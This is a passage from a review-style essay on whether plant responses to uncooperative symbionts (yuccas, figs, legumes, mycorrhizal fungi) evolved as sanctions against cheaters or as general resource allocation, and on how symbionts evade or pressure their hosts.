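Working with wild trees also limits the number of replicates. A falling tree destroyed part of one *F. maxima* experiment before the researchers could count the wasps, and a faulty freezer later ruined some samples meant for weighing. Most of the fig results come from one to four trees per species, and trees can differ a great deal. One *F. perforata* tree reduced the fitness of wasps without pollen by 57 per cent and the other by only 24 per cent, a wider gap than the one between the averages for *F. perforata* and *F. obtusifolia*.

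## Whether plant sanctions evolved to punish cheaters

When a yucca drops a flower overloaded with moth eggs, the eggs die, and when a pea plant underfeeds a poor nodule, fewer bacteria return to the soil. Natural selection may have favoured these responses because they keep moths and bacteria cooperative. Or plants may send fewer resources to any part that yields too little, whether or not another species lives there, and cheaters suffer because they live in the parts that fail.

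In *Economic contract theory tests models of mutualism* (2010), Weyl, Frederickson and colleagues defended the second explanation for both legumes and yuccas. Kiers, Denison and two colleagues criticised the paper in a letter to the journal that published it, and Weyl's group replied in January 2011. Much of the exchange was about the word "sanction", but it also raised factual questions that remain partly open.

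### Hosts as employers

An employer often sees only the results of a worker's effort, not the effort itself. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, and contract theory studies which terms of employment would still give the worker a reason to make an effort. Weyl and colleagues treated the host as the employer and the symbiont as the worker, and compared two mechanisms. Under host sanctions, as they defined them, mutualism needs hosts that punish cheaters even though doing so causes the hosts some harm. Under partner fidelity feedback, the link between the host's and symbiont's fortunes is enough to prevent cheating.

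Suppose a chain of shops closes every branch that loses money. Managers who neglect their branches lose their jobs, but so do good managers in areas that have lost their shoppers. The chain doesn't need to know why a branch failed. To punish neglect, it would have to find out. It would also have to close some neglected branches that still made money, because a threat deters nobody if the chain drops it whenever carrying it out is inconvenient. Economists call the ability to bind oneself to such a threat commitment.

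According to Weyl's group, plants resemble the first chain. In the Harvard Gazette's *I'll get mine, Jack* (2010), Frederickson said that a plant treats a cheating symbiont like infertile soil and invests in a helpful one as it would in a patch of sunlight.

In the 2010 paper's model of coevolution, costly punishment is also unlikely to evolve where it doesn't already exist. One obstacle is that the punisher shares the benefit with other plants. Suppose a yucca flower holds too many moth eggs but would still produce 30 seeds, and no other flower could use the resources it takes up. If the plant drops the flower, it loses those 30 seeds. Greedy moths then leave fewer descendants, which adds 600 seeds in later years, spread over the 500 yuccas that share the moths. The plant that dropped the flower gets about 1 of those seeds. Plants that drop such flowers therefore die out, although the yuccas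 as a group would have gained.

If dropping the flower frees resources that produce 50 seeds elsewhere on the plant, the plant gains 20 seeds at once. Selection then favours dropping the flower even if it has no effect on how moths evolve.

### What yuccas and legumes respond to

Both explanations predict that a plant will cut off a nodule that fixes no nitrogen, so most sanction experiments can't distinguish between them. The predictions differ when a plant suffers damage that its partner didn't cause, or when it stops needing what its partner supplies.

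| Situation | Costly punishment predicts | Fidelity feedback predicts | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something other than egg-laying damages a yucca's ovules | The plant keeps the flower | The plant drops the flower | Damage without eggs also leads to dropping |
| A moth lays many eggs but damages no ovules | The plant drops the flower | The plant keeps the flower | Yuccas don't selectively drop flowers with many *T. cassandra* eggs |
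| A legume gets ample nitrogen from the soil while its bacteria still fix it | The plant keeps feeding good nodules | The plant shuts nodules down | Results differ between species |
| A nodule fixes no nitrogen | The plant cuts its supply | The plant cuts its supply | The plant cuts its supply |

Denim and Tweed's *What keeps mutualists honest* (2010), a blog post by a biologist who studies yuccas, explains why the evidence on ovules surprised people in the field. They had tended to see flower-dropping as punishment because the plant destroys its own potential seeds along with the moth's eggs. Weyl's group pointed out that damage alone also makes the plant drop flowers. They argued that if dropping were punishment, the eggs themselves should trigger it.

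That evidence shows what cue the plant uses more clearly than why the plant uses it. A yucca may be unable to detect an egg. If moths cause much of the damage to ovules, a yucca under selection to punish moths could also rely on damage, and would sometimes drop a flower that no moth had harmed. Better evidence for feedback is that a yucca has to drop most of its flowers anyway, so it rarely loses anything by dropping the damaged ones.

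The nitrogen test has a similar weakness. Natural selection would be unlikely to produce a plant that keeps rewarding bacteria for their conduct when it has no use for their nitrogen, and the researchers who study sanctions had not proposed one. In West and colleagues' account, a plant stops feeding a nodule when the carbon it receives would bring a greater return elsewhere, so plentiful soil nitrogen could lead the plant to close all its nodules. The evidence is also mixed. Heavy fertiliser made barrel medick nodules fail, as the feedback explanation predicts, but fertilised *Lotus strigosus* went on favouring its better strains.

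### The exchange of 2011

Kiers and colleagues objected that the 2010 model gave each host one symbiont, while many hosts have several at once. The number matters because one-to-one partnerships have no free-rider problem. *A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co‐evolution model explains mutualism stability* pairs a single plant with a single fungus, and there a change that harms one also harms the other.

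With many symbionts, the link weakens. *Host control and the evolution of cooperation in host microbiomes* expresses the feedback that reaches a symbiont as

feedback = R × b × x + (1 − R) × b̄ × x

Here R is the relatedness of the symbionts on one host, b is the symbiont's own level of cooperation, b̄ is the average level under the host's control, and x is how much the host benefits from cooperation. Only the part that contains b depends on what the symbiont does. If ten unrelated strains share a host equally, R is about 0.1, so each strain receives only about a tenth of the return it would get if it had the host to itself.

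In *Reply to Kiers et al* (2011), Weyl, Frederickson and colleagues agreed that hosts have many symbionts but replied that plants are modular, meaning that a plant can reduce or withdraw its investment in one shoot, flower or root after damage or a shortage. Each part is therefore something like a separate host. Most nodules start from one or a few bacterial cells, so R within a nodule is often close to 1, even when R across the whole plant is low.

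"Feedback" therefore has two meanings in this literature. In West and colleagues' models, and in Akçay and Simms's, it works through the growth of the whole plant and is too weak to stop one nodule from cheating. In the 2011 reply, it works through the plant's treatment of one part and can be strong. The models don't contradict each other on this point, because feedback in the reply's sense is close to what West and colleagues call a sanction.

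Modularity fails when cooperators and cheaters share a part of the plant, a limit Weyl and colleagues accepted. They discussed yucca flowers that several moths visit. If one cheating moth does enough damage to make the plant drop a flower, cheaters reliably suffer, and cooperative moths escape as long as they don't lay eggs in the same flower. Shared figs are a harder case, because a wasp without pollen does well in a fig that another wasp has pollinated.

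#### What counts as a sanction

In the letter, Kiers and colleagues also argued that the 2010 paper misread the literature on sanctions. They said they had used the term for an efficient way for a host to distribute resources among partners of different value, with any harm to the poor ones as a side effect, and never for costly punishment that evolved to discipline symbionts. Jandér, Herre and Simms (2012) also describe the harm as a by-product of plants allocating resources to the tissues that benefit them most.

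Weyl and colleagues agreed with this account of what hosts do. They said they had made the same argument and had followed dictionaries and earlier usage in calling the process partner fidelity feedback. So Weyl meant costly punishment when he told the Harvard Gazette that the team had proved the host sanction theory wrong. The table applies the competing definitions to a yucca that drops a flower because of damaged ovules.

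| Source | What makes a host's response a sanction | Does the yucca sanction the moth? |
|---|---|---|
| Jandér and Herre (2016) | It lowers the fitness of uncooperative symbionts | Yes, if overusing moths lose more |
| Weyl and colleagues | It is costly punishment of cheaters | No, if dropping the flower benefits the plant |
| *Let the right one in* | It evolved anew as an adaptation to maintain mutualism | No, if yuccas had the response before they had the moths |

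Biologists have used both "sanctions" and "feedback" for the same kind of plant response. *Cordia nodosa* is a tropical plant that houses ants in swellings on its stems, and the ants protect new shoots from leaf-eating insects. In *Selection for protection in an ant-plant mutualism*, Edwards, Hassall and colleagues (2006) cut leaves from shoots that ants were patrolling, to imitate the damage insects would do if the ants failed to protect them. The swellings on those shoots grew less and died more often than those on other shoots. Edwards and colleagues presented the experiment as a test for retaliatory sanctions. One of them, Douglas Yu, also co-wrote the 2010 paper, which called responses of this kind feedback.

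#### Disagreements about the biology

The third objection was that the 2010 paper got the biology of legumes wrong. Weyl and colleagues strongly disagreed. Their case depended on plants shutting down nodules when they can get nitrogen from the soil with less energy, even though the bacteria go on fixing it for a time. Experiments can settle whether plants do this, and so far the answer seems to vary with the species and perhaps with the amount of nitrogen in the soil.

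They also denied having confused nitrogen gas with the ammonia that bacteria make from it. Weyl's group noted that the 2003 soybean experiment, which used argon to imitate cheating, works as a test only if plants can't measure nitrogen gas directly. If they could, the experiment might instead show how plants respond to air without nitrogen. Either way, it lends some support to the feedback view, since the plants penalised normal bacteria that had failed only because the researchers removed the gas.

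According to the reply, researchers must show that cheaters lose more from the host's response than they gain by cheating, not just that they suffer from it. This requirement should matter to both sides, and it holds however a sanction is defined. In the earlier example with 100 nodules, a plant that withheld 10 per cent of a defecting nodule's carbon would meet the looser definition of a sanction but would not make cheating unprofitable.

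### Which came first

Plant sanctions may be a pre-adaptation, a trait that evolved for one use and later served another. Plants without these partners also give up on failing parts. Stephenson (1981) reviewed why plants shed flowers and young fruit, and found that the species that regularly shed a large proportion of them are very diverse in ancestry and ecology. Shedding is therefore too widespread to have begun as a response to moths that eat seeds. But heavy shedding isn't necessarily selective, and only selective shedding penalises moths that overuse a flower.

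Acacias that house ants provide a closer parallel. These trees give up branches that have lost many leaves to insects. The ants nest mostly on the young, vulnerable shoots, so ants that fail to protect them lose their housing. But according to Denim and Tweed, plants without ants also kill off damaged branches, so ants can't be the reason plants do this in general.

A comparison like this shows that a response can exist without the partnership. To find out whether the partnership has strengthened the response, researchers would have to measure it in both groups. They could use a needle to damage the same proportion of ovules in yuccas and in related plants with other pollinators, such as agaves. Suppose a damaged agave flower is half as likely as an intact one to become fruit. If the figure is also about half in yuccas, the test has detected no effect of the partnership. If it is a tenth,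 selection may have strengthened an old response after the moths arrived. Yuccas would still be only one or two independent cases, and they differ from agaves in more than their pollinators.

For legumes, the comparable case is a root that takes up no nitrogen. Some legumes, such as redbuds, don't form nodules. A researcher could supply nitrogen to half of a redbud's roots, measure how much carbon the plant diverts from the other half, and compare this with how much a related legume diverts from a poor nodule. If the second plant cut carbon more steeply, that would suggest a new kind of control evolved with nodules. Two features look hard to explain by general root behaviour. Legumes can restrict the flow of oxygen to a nodule, though they need this control anyway to protect the enzyme that fixes nitrogen. Some legumes also break down only the cells that house ineffective bacteria.

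If dropping figs without seeds were just an older response that had nothing to do with cheating, passively pollinated figs should do it too. A study in Panama, done for another purpose, found that only the actively pollinated species, where cheating is a risk, penalised wasps without pollen. This suggests that selection has adjusted the response to that risk, at least in figs, which the 2010 paper didn't use as evidence. But the study included only two passive species. Passive figs almost always receive pollen, so they may also have lost an older response because they rarely needed it.

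*Let the right one in* reserves "sanction" for responses that evolved anew and "feedback" for those that plants already had for general purposes. Neither term fits well when selection has modified an old response. Feathers, for example, probably evolved before flight, and selection later reshaped them for it. If moths have strengthened an old response in yuccas, that response would belong partly to each category.

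### How much of a threat cheaters are

Selection can favour hosts that punish cheaters only if there are enough cheaters to matter. In 2013 Frederickson reviewed the evidence from yuccas, figs and legumes and concluded that cheaters are too uncommon in these systems to have selected for sanctions. She suggested that hosts might instead have adapted to partners that vary in quality for reasons unrelated to cheating, or that their responses might be older than the cheaters, so that the partnership was stable from the outset.

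Sanctions would themselves make cheaters uncommon. In Panama, wasps without pollen are very rare in *Ficus citrifolia*, the species that penalises them most. Counting wasps can't show whether the penalty keeps cheaters rare or whether they were always too rare to have influenced how it evolved. In Foster and Kokko's simulations, even a small but steady inflow of uncooperative symbionts favoured discrimination by the host, provided that choosing between partners didn't reduce the host's fitness much.

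Jones and colleagues (2015) questioned whether the symbionts usually called cheaters really are cheaters. They proposed that cheating must raise a symbiont's fitness above that of other symbionts and lower its host's fitness below that of other hosts. A strain that fixes no nitrogen and leaves half as many offspring as its neighbours is a bad partner, but it won't spread and so poses no threat. When they applied these criteria to several well-studied mutualisms, they found many poor partners but very little fitness data showing that any were cheaters.

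Newer evidence from *Acmispon strigosus*, a Californian plant called *Lotus strigosus* in earlier experiments, weakens that conclusion. Researchers grew bacterial strains from several wild populations on the plants one at a time, and some strains that gave almost no benefit did better than the helpful ones. Strains that helped the plant less were also more common in their wild populations. We would expect both results if some strains really cheat. Testing strains one at a time misses any penalty that applies only when a better strain is on the same roots, but the pattern in the wild includes whatever penalties the plants impose there.

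#### Why poor strains persist

Poor strains may persist despite legume sanctions because the plant's control has gaps. An experiment on *Acmispon strigosus* tested three explanations of this kind, using plants from six populations and three strains of differing value. The strains had consistent effects on all the plants, which counts against the idea that poor strains survive on the plants they suit. Control held up at nearly saturating levels of nitrogen, so the results didn't support the idea that fertiliser relaxes control and lets poor strains spread in rich soil. The plants also sanctioned the poor strains consistently, but they differed in how much they invested in nodules overall, which might leave room for poor strains in some populations.

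Other legumes vary in how selective they are. In *Genetic variation in host selectivity and adaptive strain enrichment in legume-rhizobia symbiosis*, Burghardt, Sydow and colleagues reanalysed data on 202 lines of barrel medick and found genetic differences in how far the plants restrict the variety of strains in their nodules. They describe the plants' enrichment of better strains as imperfect and dependent on the host. This is in slight tension with the evolution experiment on the same species, in which beneficial strains increased with all five plant lines. The Molecular Ecologist took that result to mean that plant populations might be domesticating their local soil bacteria. If so, a strain adapted to one plant population could look like a poor partner on another, though the *Acmispon* experiment found no such mismatch.

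Plants also have to build a nodule before they can respond to how well it performs. *Carbon allocation and competition maintain variation in plant root mutualisms* models this by separating the carbon a plant uses to establish a partnership from the carbon it later allocates based on the partner's performance. Even a plant that strongly favours good partners therefore gives carbon to poor ones at first. In the model, mutualists and non-mutualists can coexist when the plant discriminates strongly and cooperation requires little of the symbiont.

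Partner recognition may also let some low-quality symbionts escape sanctions. Hosts respond to symbionts' chemical signals as well as to what symbionts deliver, and separate genes may control the two. In one model that assumed separate genes, variation in symbiont quality persisted without destabilising the partnership.

The other group of explanations concerns what happens outside the nodule. Burghardt and diCenzo, in *The evolutionary ecology of rhizobia*, describe how the bacteria compete in soil, on and around the root, in the threads through which they infect it, and in nodules both before and after these begin to break down. A strain can do badly at one of these stages and well at another. If a poor strain leaves its nodules with half as many cells as a good one, but each cell is three times as likely to survive until it meets the next plant, the poor strain ends up with 50 per cent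 more surviving cells. A legume's sanctions could then work exactly as the experiments suggest and still fail to make the strain rarer.

Frederickson's argument about the origin of sanctions is strongest if uncooperative partners are rare and always have been. But where poor strains persist for reasons beyond the plant's control, each generation of plants encounters them, and selection can favor plants that respond well, whether or not the strains count as cheaters under Jones and colleagues' definition.

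### A wider claim about enforcement

Ågren, Davies and Foster argued in 2019 that cooperation relies on enforcement at every level of life, from genomes to partnerships between species. Cells silence transposable elements, stretches of DNA that copy themselves at the expense of the rest of the genome. Bodies suppress cells that would grow into cancers, and workers in some bee colonies destroy eggs that other workers have laid. Their example between species is host sanctions in mutualisms. Ågren and his colleagues also built mathematical models of what these cases have in common, partly because biologists who work at different levels use different terms for similar processes.

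Engelhardt and Taborsky objected that such a broad definition of enforcement doesn't help to explain how cooperation evolves. Selfish elements in the genome plausibly drove the evolution of mechanisms that silence transposable elements, but shedding damaged flowers would be useful to a yucca even without moths. If both count as enforcement, finding enforcement everywhere doesn't show that selection for enforcement produced it in every case.

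The broad term "enforcement" is still useful for studying how symbionts evolve, because it groups mechanisms by their effect on selfish behaviour, and that effect is what matters for selection on the symbiont. A moth that loses a third more of its eggs by overusing a flower is under the same selection whether the plant's response arose 100 million years ago or with the first yucca moth. Ågren, Davies and Foster's survey supports the claim that cooperation usually depends on something that reduces the benefit of selfishness, but it is weaker evidence that the partner in control evolved to provide it.

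### What the dispute changes

Under either explanation, the plant controls what its symbionts need, and none of the evidence about origins alters that.

The explanations differ on what should happen when cheaters disappear. In Foster and Kokko's model, hosts stop choosing between partners. A general-purpose response would persist, because insects, drought and poor soil would keep it useful. Partnerships that depend on a general-purpose response could therefore be more secure than those that depend on one specialised for punishing cheaters.

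A general-purpose response also works only against losses that the host would react to anyway. Selection should favor policing hosts that detect new ways of cheating, but a host that only manages its own resources may never respond to a partner that cheats without causing the usual signs of trouble. The yucca's lack of response to *T. cassandra* eggs fits this, although the plant may have been under little selection to evolve a better response because most of those eggs die of other causes.

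The dispute also affects how we explain why the host is so often the one that enforces cooperation. If plants evolved to punish cheaters, we might expect their partners to have evolved punishment too, and we would need to explain why they rarely seem to have done so. If plants merely withdraw resources from parts that bring little benefit, hosts do most of the enforcing because a plant can spare some of its many parts, while each symbiont has only one host.

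But a host that responds only to its own returns favours cooperation for as long as it needs what cooperation brings. Once barrel medick had plenty of fertiliser, even its cooperative bacteria lost out.

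## Evidence of power held by the smaller partner

Legumes, figs and yuccas can cut off nodules, fruits and flowers because they control the supplies inside them. Their symbionts also have some power, because they can evade this control. A wasp without pollen does so by sharing a fig with a pollinator, and the yucca moth *T. cassandra* does so by laying its eggs where they damage no ovules. A symbiont can also manipulate the host by changing how the host's body works to benefit the symbiont, or supply less to a host that gives it less.

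Only this last ability is a sanction, because it alone affects whether the host gains by holding back. Suppose some pea plants feed their bacteria less than others do. If the bacteria evade or manipulate the plant, they may do well anyway, and selection will favour plants that can prevent this rather than plants that feed their bacteria more. But if bacteria fixed less nitrogen on the plants that fed them less, those plants would leave fewer seeds, and selection would favour plants that fed their bacteria more.

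Some insects and bacteria take over their hosts' reproduction, but those relationships are not mutualisms. Among mutualists, rhizobia provide the best evidence of evasion and manipulation, and fungi provide the best evidence of conditional supply.

### Blocking a plant hormone

Legumes limit how many nodules they form partly through ethylene, a gaseous hormone. In *Ethylene and 1-Aminocyclopropane-1-carboxylate (ACC) in Plant–Bacterial Interactions*, Nascimento, Rossi and Glick (2018) describe how the enzyme ACC synthase produces a small molecule, ACC, which a second enzyme turns into ethylene. Both ethylene and ACC generally inhibit nodulation. A barrel medick mutant that can't respond to ethylene forms more nodules than normal plants, and several legumes form far fewer nodules when treated with ethylene or ACC.

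*Bradyrhizobium elkanii*, which forms nodules on soybeans and several other legumes, secretes rhizobitoxine, a compound that reduces the plant's ethylene production by blocking the enzyme ACC synthase. On mung beans, mutant bacteria that couldn't make rhizobitoxine formed fewer mature nodules than normal bacteria. Adding other inhibitors of ethylene production partly restored the number, so the difference was at least partly due to ethylene. But some experiments on soybeans and cowpeas found no significant difference in the number of nodules.

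Bacteria can lower a plant's ethylene without harming the plant. Many rhizobia and other soil bacteria also lower ethylene, using an enzyme that breaks down ACC, and Nascimento and colleagues describe some that improve plant growth and stress tolerance. Rhizobitoxine can be harmful, since it turns the leaves of some soybean varieties yellow, and some bacteria that cause plant diseases also make it. Researchers have to measure the effects on both partners to tell exploitation from help.

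Ratcliff and Denison (2009), in *Rhizobitoxine producers gain more poly-3-hydroxybutyrate in symbiosis than do competing rhizobia*, compared two strains living on the same plant, the tropical legume *Macroptilium atropurpureum*. The strains were genetically the same except that only one made rhizobitoxine. The producers accumulated 47 per cent more PHB, the storage polymer that rhizobia can live on after they leave a nodule. Rhizobitoxine also reduced the plant's growth. Because the strains shared a host, the difference in PHB can't be due to one strain having a healthier plant.

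The plant probably loses because PHB and nitrogen fixation draw on the same carbon. Ratcliff, Kadam and Denison describe a trade-off between the two in *Poly-3-hydroxybutyrate (PHB) supports survival and reproduction in starving rhizobia*, which creates a conflict of interest over how much PHB the bacteria store. Nascimento and colleagues suggest that lower ethylene weakens the plant's sanctions against bacteria that store carbon instead of fixing nitrogen. That would explain the result, but researchers would have to measure these sanctions with and without rhizobitoxine to confirm it.

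#### What the extra reserve is worth

A reserve that is 47 per cent larger doesn't mean 47 per cent more descendants. Suppose, hypothetically, that a bacterium that makes no rhizobitoxine leaves its nodule with enough PHB to produce one more cell, so one cell becomes two. A rhizobitoxine producer with 47 per cent more PHB would become 2.47 cells, an advantage of about 24 per cent. If the ordinary reserve were enough for only a fifth of a cell, the advantage would be about 8 per cent.

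In *Resource hoarding facilitates cheating in the legume-rhizobia symbiosis*, Ratcliff (2010) reports that rhizobitoxine reduces the number of bacteria per nodule for every strain on the plant, because the plant grows less. If the reduction were 20 per cent, the producer would leave about 1.98 descendants and its neighbour 1.6 for every 2 that a bacterium would leave on an unaffected plant. The producer would still be 24 per cent ahead of its neighbour, but it would do no better than bacteria on plants without producers.

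Rhizobitoxine therefore creates the same free-rider problem as failing to fix nitrogen. The producer keeps the extra PHB, while all the strains on the plant share the harm. A strain that occupied the whole root system alone would have no neighbours to outdo and would bear all of the harm. In the example, its gains and losses would roughly cancel out.

Ratcliff, Underbakke and Denison (2011), in *Measuring the fitness of symbiotic rhizobia*, compared strains that differed in rhizobitoxine production and found that counting bacteria without measuring PHB could give the wrong answer about which strain did better. The relationship between nodule size and the number of bacteria also differed drastically between strains.

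### Cutting up the plant's signals

Barrel medick, like peas and alfalfa, uses peptides to turn its bacteria into a form that fixes nitrogen but can't reproduce. It makes hundreds of these nodule-specific cysteine-rich (NCR) peptides and secretes them into the compartments where the bacteria live. At high doses the peptides can kill bacteria, according to *A conserved rhizobial peptidase that interacts with host-derived symbiotic peptides* (Benedict, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021). At lower doses they make bacterial membranes leaky and cause the cells to copy their DNA repeatedly without dividing.

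These changes probably help with nitrogen fixation and nutrient exchange, as well as keeping the bacteria from multiplying. Some of the peptides are essential to the partnership, because plants that lack them get no nitrogen and the bacteria in their nodules may die. Other legumes, including *Lotus* and soybeans, manage without making any NCR peptides, according to *Enacting partner specificity in legume–rhizobia symbioses*.

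Some pairs of barrel medick and rhizobia form nodules that never fix nitrogen, partly because of a bacterial enzyme called HrrP. In *Rhizobial peptidase HrrP cleaves host-encoded signaling peptides and mediates symbiotic compatibility*, Price, Tanner and colleagues (2015) studied naturally occurring plasmids, pieces of DNA separate from the main chromosome. Bacteria that carried these plasmids multiplied more inside nodules, but the nodules failed to develop fully. A single gene from one of the plasmids, *hrrP*, could produce both effects, which depended on its enzyme's ability to cut up proteins. In the laboratory, the purified enzyme broke down a range of the plant's NCR peptides.

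HrrP probably cuts NCR peptides inside the bacteria, where conditions tend to break the chemical bonds that make the peptides nearly impervious to it. Benedict and colleagues suggest that a transport protein in the bacterial membrane helps by bringing the peptides in before they can damage the membrane. Using HrrP is closer to evasion than to manipulation because it destroys a signal that has already reached the bacterium, whereas rhizobitoxine changes how much hormone the plant makes.

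HrrP's effect depends on both partners. In one strain of bacteria, *hrrP* significantly reduced the growth of barrel medick line A20 but not of line A17. Price and colleagues also found that the effect varied with the genetic make-up of the strain carrying the gene. Plants differ in how much they make of each NCR peptide, so an enzyme that cuts some peptides better than others would matter more in some plants.

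#### HrrP in wild strains

In *Negotiating mutualism*, Wendlandt, Roberts and colleagues (2022) tested whether *hrrP*, a gene that can let bacteria multiply at the plant's expense, usually has this effect in nature. They took 12 wild strains of a related bacterium, *Ensifer medicae*, that carried the gene and disrupted it in each one. They then grew burr medick, another close relative of alfalfa, with either the normal or the altered version of a single strain, and harvested the plants about six weeks later.

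On average, both partners did slightly better when the bacteria had a working *hrrP*. The gene increased the mass of the plant's shoots by 11 per cent and the number of nodules by 34 per cent. It also increased the number of bacteria in a nodule by 7 per cent on a logarithmic scale, so a nodule that would have held a million bacteria would hold about 2.6 million.

The gene's effect varied a lot around these averages. Wendlandt and colleagues measured five traits in each of the 12 strains, which gave 60 estimates of the effect. Only 4 were clearly negative, 15 were clearly positive, and 41 couldn't be distinguished from zero. In one strain the gene did make plants smaller, but it also reduced the number of bacteria per nodule, so it harmed both partners.

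The results also changed when the researchers tested five of the strains again the following year. On the same plant line, *hrrP* increased the shoot mass of these strains' hosts by 1 per cent in 2018 but reduced it by 27 per cent in 2019. Of the 17 effects the researchers could compare between the two years, 9 were inconsistent. Effects were more consistent between two plant lines grown in the same year, where 14 of 17 agreed.

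Wendlandt and colleagues interpret these results with a "working balance" hypothesis, in which too little NCR activity would leave the bacteria undeveloped and too much would change them so drastically that they couldn't fix nitrogen. Both partners would do best at a moderate level, and a bacterium that destroys some of the peptides might be correcting an excess. The plants still had about 6 per cent less shoot mass per nodule on average, because the gene increased nodules more than shoots. This may be a subtle form of exploitation in which both partners gain but the bacteria gain more.

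HrrP may also be the strongest example of a wider ability. Benedict and colleagues identified 131 genes for protein-cutting enzymes in one strain of rhizobia and tested 28 of the enzymes by making the bacteria overproduce them. Only one, SapA, reliably reduced plant growth. SapA is HrrP's closest relative among the strain's core genes and also cuts NCR peptides, and all 23 fully sequenced strains of the species have its gene. But an overproduced enzyme may act differently than it does at normal levels.

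Hosts can also limit the gains from evasion. *Host control by Acmispon strigosus constrains fitness gains of ineffective Bradyrhizobium symbionts* (2024) reports that plant control limited how much ineffective bacteria could gain in mixed infections. This result and barrel medick's resistant A17 line fit the expectation that selection on hosts favours resistance to evasion. The bacteria do not make the plant treat them better in either case.

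### Fungi that can withhold phosphorus

Arbuscular mycorrhizal fungi use threads to take up phosphorus and other minerals from the soil and carry them into plant roots, where the fungi form tiny branching structures, called arbuscules, inside the plant's cells. The plant supplies sugars and lipids in return. The fungi can't live without plants, but one fungus can connect to many roots, and one plant usually houses several fungi.

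In *Reciprocal rewards stabilize cooperation in the mycorrhizal symbiosis*, Kiers, Duhamel and colleagues (2011) varied how much plants and fungi each contributed. They used isotopes, distinguishable forms of an element, to trace carbon from plants to fungi and phosphorus from fungi to roots. Plants sent more carbon to the fungi that supplied more nutrients, and fungi increased the supply of nutrients only to roots that provided more carbohydrate. The researchers concluded that the partnership is stable because both sides have control, and that the fungus can't be "enslaved", unlike the symbiont in many other mutualisms.

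#### Why many partners matter

A fungus can penalise a root by moving its phosphorus to another root. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a fungus has 10 units of phosphorus for each root it connects to and shares out the total in proportion to the carbon each root supplies:

phosphorus to a root = total phosphorus × (that root's carbon / carbon from all roots)

If every root supplies the same amount of carbon, each receives 10 units of phosphorus. If one root then halves its carbon, its loss depends on how many other roots the fungus has. A single root still gets all 10 units because it receives the whole supply. With two roots, the one that cut its carbon gets about 6.7 units, a third less than before. With ten roots, it gets about 5.3 units, 47 per cent less. The more roots the fungus connects to, the closer the percentage loss comes to the 50 per cent cut in carbon.

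A fungus that moves phosphorus from a poor source of carbon to a better one also avoids the free-rider problem that makes retaliation unprofitable for a nodule, because it can gain directly from the move. It gains only if the better root sends its extra carbon to that fungus rather than equally to all the fungi on it. The fungus's response therefore works best when plants also discriminate between fungi, as Kiers and colleagues found they do.

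Having many partners protects the plant as well. If one fungus provides too little phosphorus for the carbon it receives, the plant can give more carbon to another fungus in the same roots. Both sides can therefore switch partners, like buyers and sellers in a market, whereas in a nodule only the plant can.

#### Disputes over how general it is

Werner, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Tracking plant preference for higher‐quality mycorrhizal symbionts under varying CO2 conditions*, grew plants with fungi of differing quality for several plant generations. As carbon dioxide levels rose, the more beneficial fungus became relatively more abundant. This is evidence that plants favour better fungi, but the experiment didn't test whether fungi favour better plants.

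Ectomycorrhizas, the partnerships many trees form with fungi around their root tips, give mixed evidence. *Digging Deeper*, a review, describes a study of beech in which the parts of the fungus richest in nitrogen were also rich in carbon from the tree, as expected if the partners reward each other. In a study of a pine and its fungus, root tips with more nitrogen also received more carbon, but so did root tips that had no fungus. The review points out that the tree may simply send carbon wherever it detects nitrogen. The same problem arises in the dispute over yuccas and legumes, where a general rule for allocating resources can look like a response to a partner.

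The strongest challenge to the idea that fungi hold power over their plants comes from plants under attack. *Phytophagy impacts the quality and quantity of plant carbon resources* describes experiments in which parasitic nematodes, small worms that feed on roots, caused plants to supply far less carbon to their mycorrhizal fungi. The fungi largely kept supplying nitrogen and phosphorus, though this supply should have fallen if they adjusted it closely to the carbon they received. Experiments with aphids have produced similar results.

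*Phytophagy impacts the quality and quantity of plant carbon resources* suggests that the reduced carbon may still have been enough to maintain the fungus and keep nutrients flowing. The number of hosts may matter too. In the arithmetic above, a fungus connected to only one root still sends that root all its phosphorus after the root halves the carbon it supplies. So an experiment with a single plant could show no penalty even if the same fungus would impose one in a meadow with many plants. Researchers could test this by repeating the nematode experiment with a second, healthy plant within the fungus's reach.

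Plants also give symbionts some carbon regardless of what they receive in return. *Carbon allocation and competition maintain variation in plant root mutualisms* cites an estimate that plants preferentially send 25 per cent of the carbon they fix to a beneficial mycorrhizal fungus in exchange for phosphorus, and a smaller but consistent share to roots and symbionts indiscriminately. A fungus that stops supplying phosphorus to a plant may therefore still receive some of that plant's carbon, which makes withholding less risky for the fungus.

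#### Does the fungus sanction the plant?

In *From invitation to eviction*, Korai, Korai and colleagues (2026) say that before calling a plant's treatment of a fungus a sanction, researchers must measure differences in what the fungi contribute, show that the plant treats them differently as a result, and show that the worse treatment reduces the poorer fungus's growth or reproduction. Without evidence of the last step, they recommend the term "preferential allocation". By that standard, even the plant's side of the exchange is less certain than accounts of reciprocal rewards imply. Korai and colleagues conclude that nobody has adequately shown that plants assess individual arbuscules by their performance. Arbuscules break down regularly, so a plant that dismantles one isn't necessarily responding to a poor supply.

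The same standard applies to evidence that a fungus enforces cooperation by a plant. Kiers and colleagues' result covers the first two steps, because roots differed in how much carbon they supplied and the fungi sent them different amounts of nutrients. The last step would be to show that plants holding back carbon leave fewer offspring because of the fungus's response. They might not, since a plant might replace the lost nutrients through another fungus or take up more phosphorus through its own roots.

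A direct test could connect one fungus to two plants and shade one of them, so that it has less carbon to give. Shading alone would reduce the number of seeds, so the experiment would also need shaded plants whose fungus had no other partner. If shaded plants set fewer seeds when their fungus was also connected to a neighbour, the fungus's behaviour would account for the difference. The mycorrhizal evidence comes close to showing that a symbiont penalises an individual host, but establishing this would take a positive result from a test like this one. The evidence from rhizobia is weaker, because the main experiments varied what the bacteria supplied and not what the plant supplied.

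Mycorrhizal fungi may also have other kinds of power. Korai and colleagues describe fungal proteins, small RNAs and a signalling peptide that can act on the plant's regulatory pathways. These effects could count as manipulation, but for several of the molecules, researchers have not yet shown that the fungus delivers them naturally or that disabling them makes a difference. Korai and colleagues call the relationship asymmetrical but reciprocal, and say the plant has substantial but not absolute control.

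### What gives the smaller side leverage

A symbiont with several hosts has more leverage than one with a single host, partly because it can still trade with the others when one cuts it off. The bacteria in a sanctioned nodule have no other source of carbon. A plant that dismantles an arbuscule ends one point of exchange, but Korai and colleagues note that the fungus is still connected elsewhere. The fungus therefore has a much better outside option than the bacteria.

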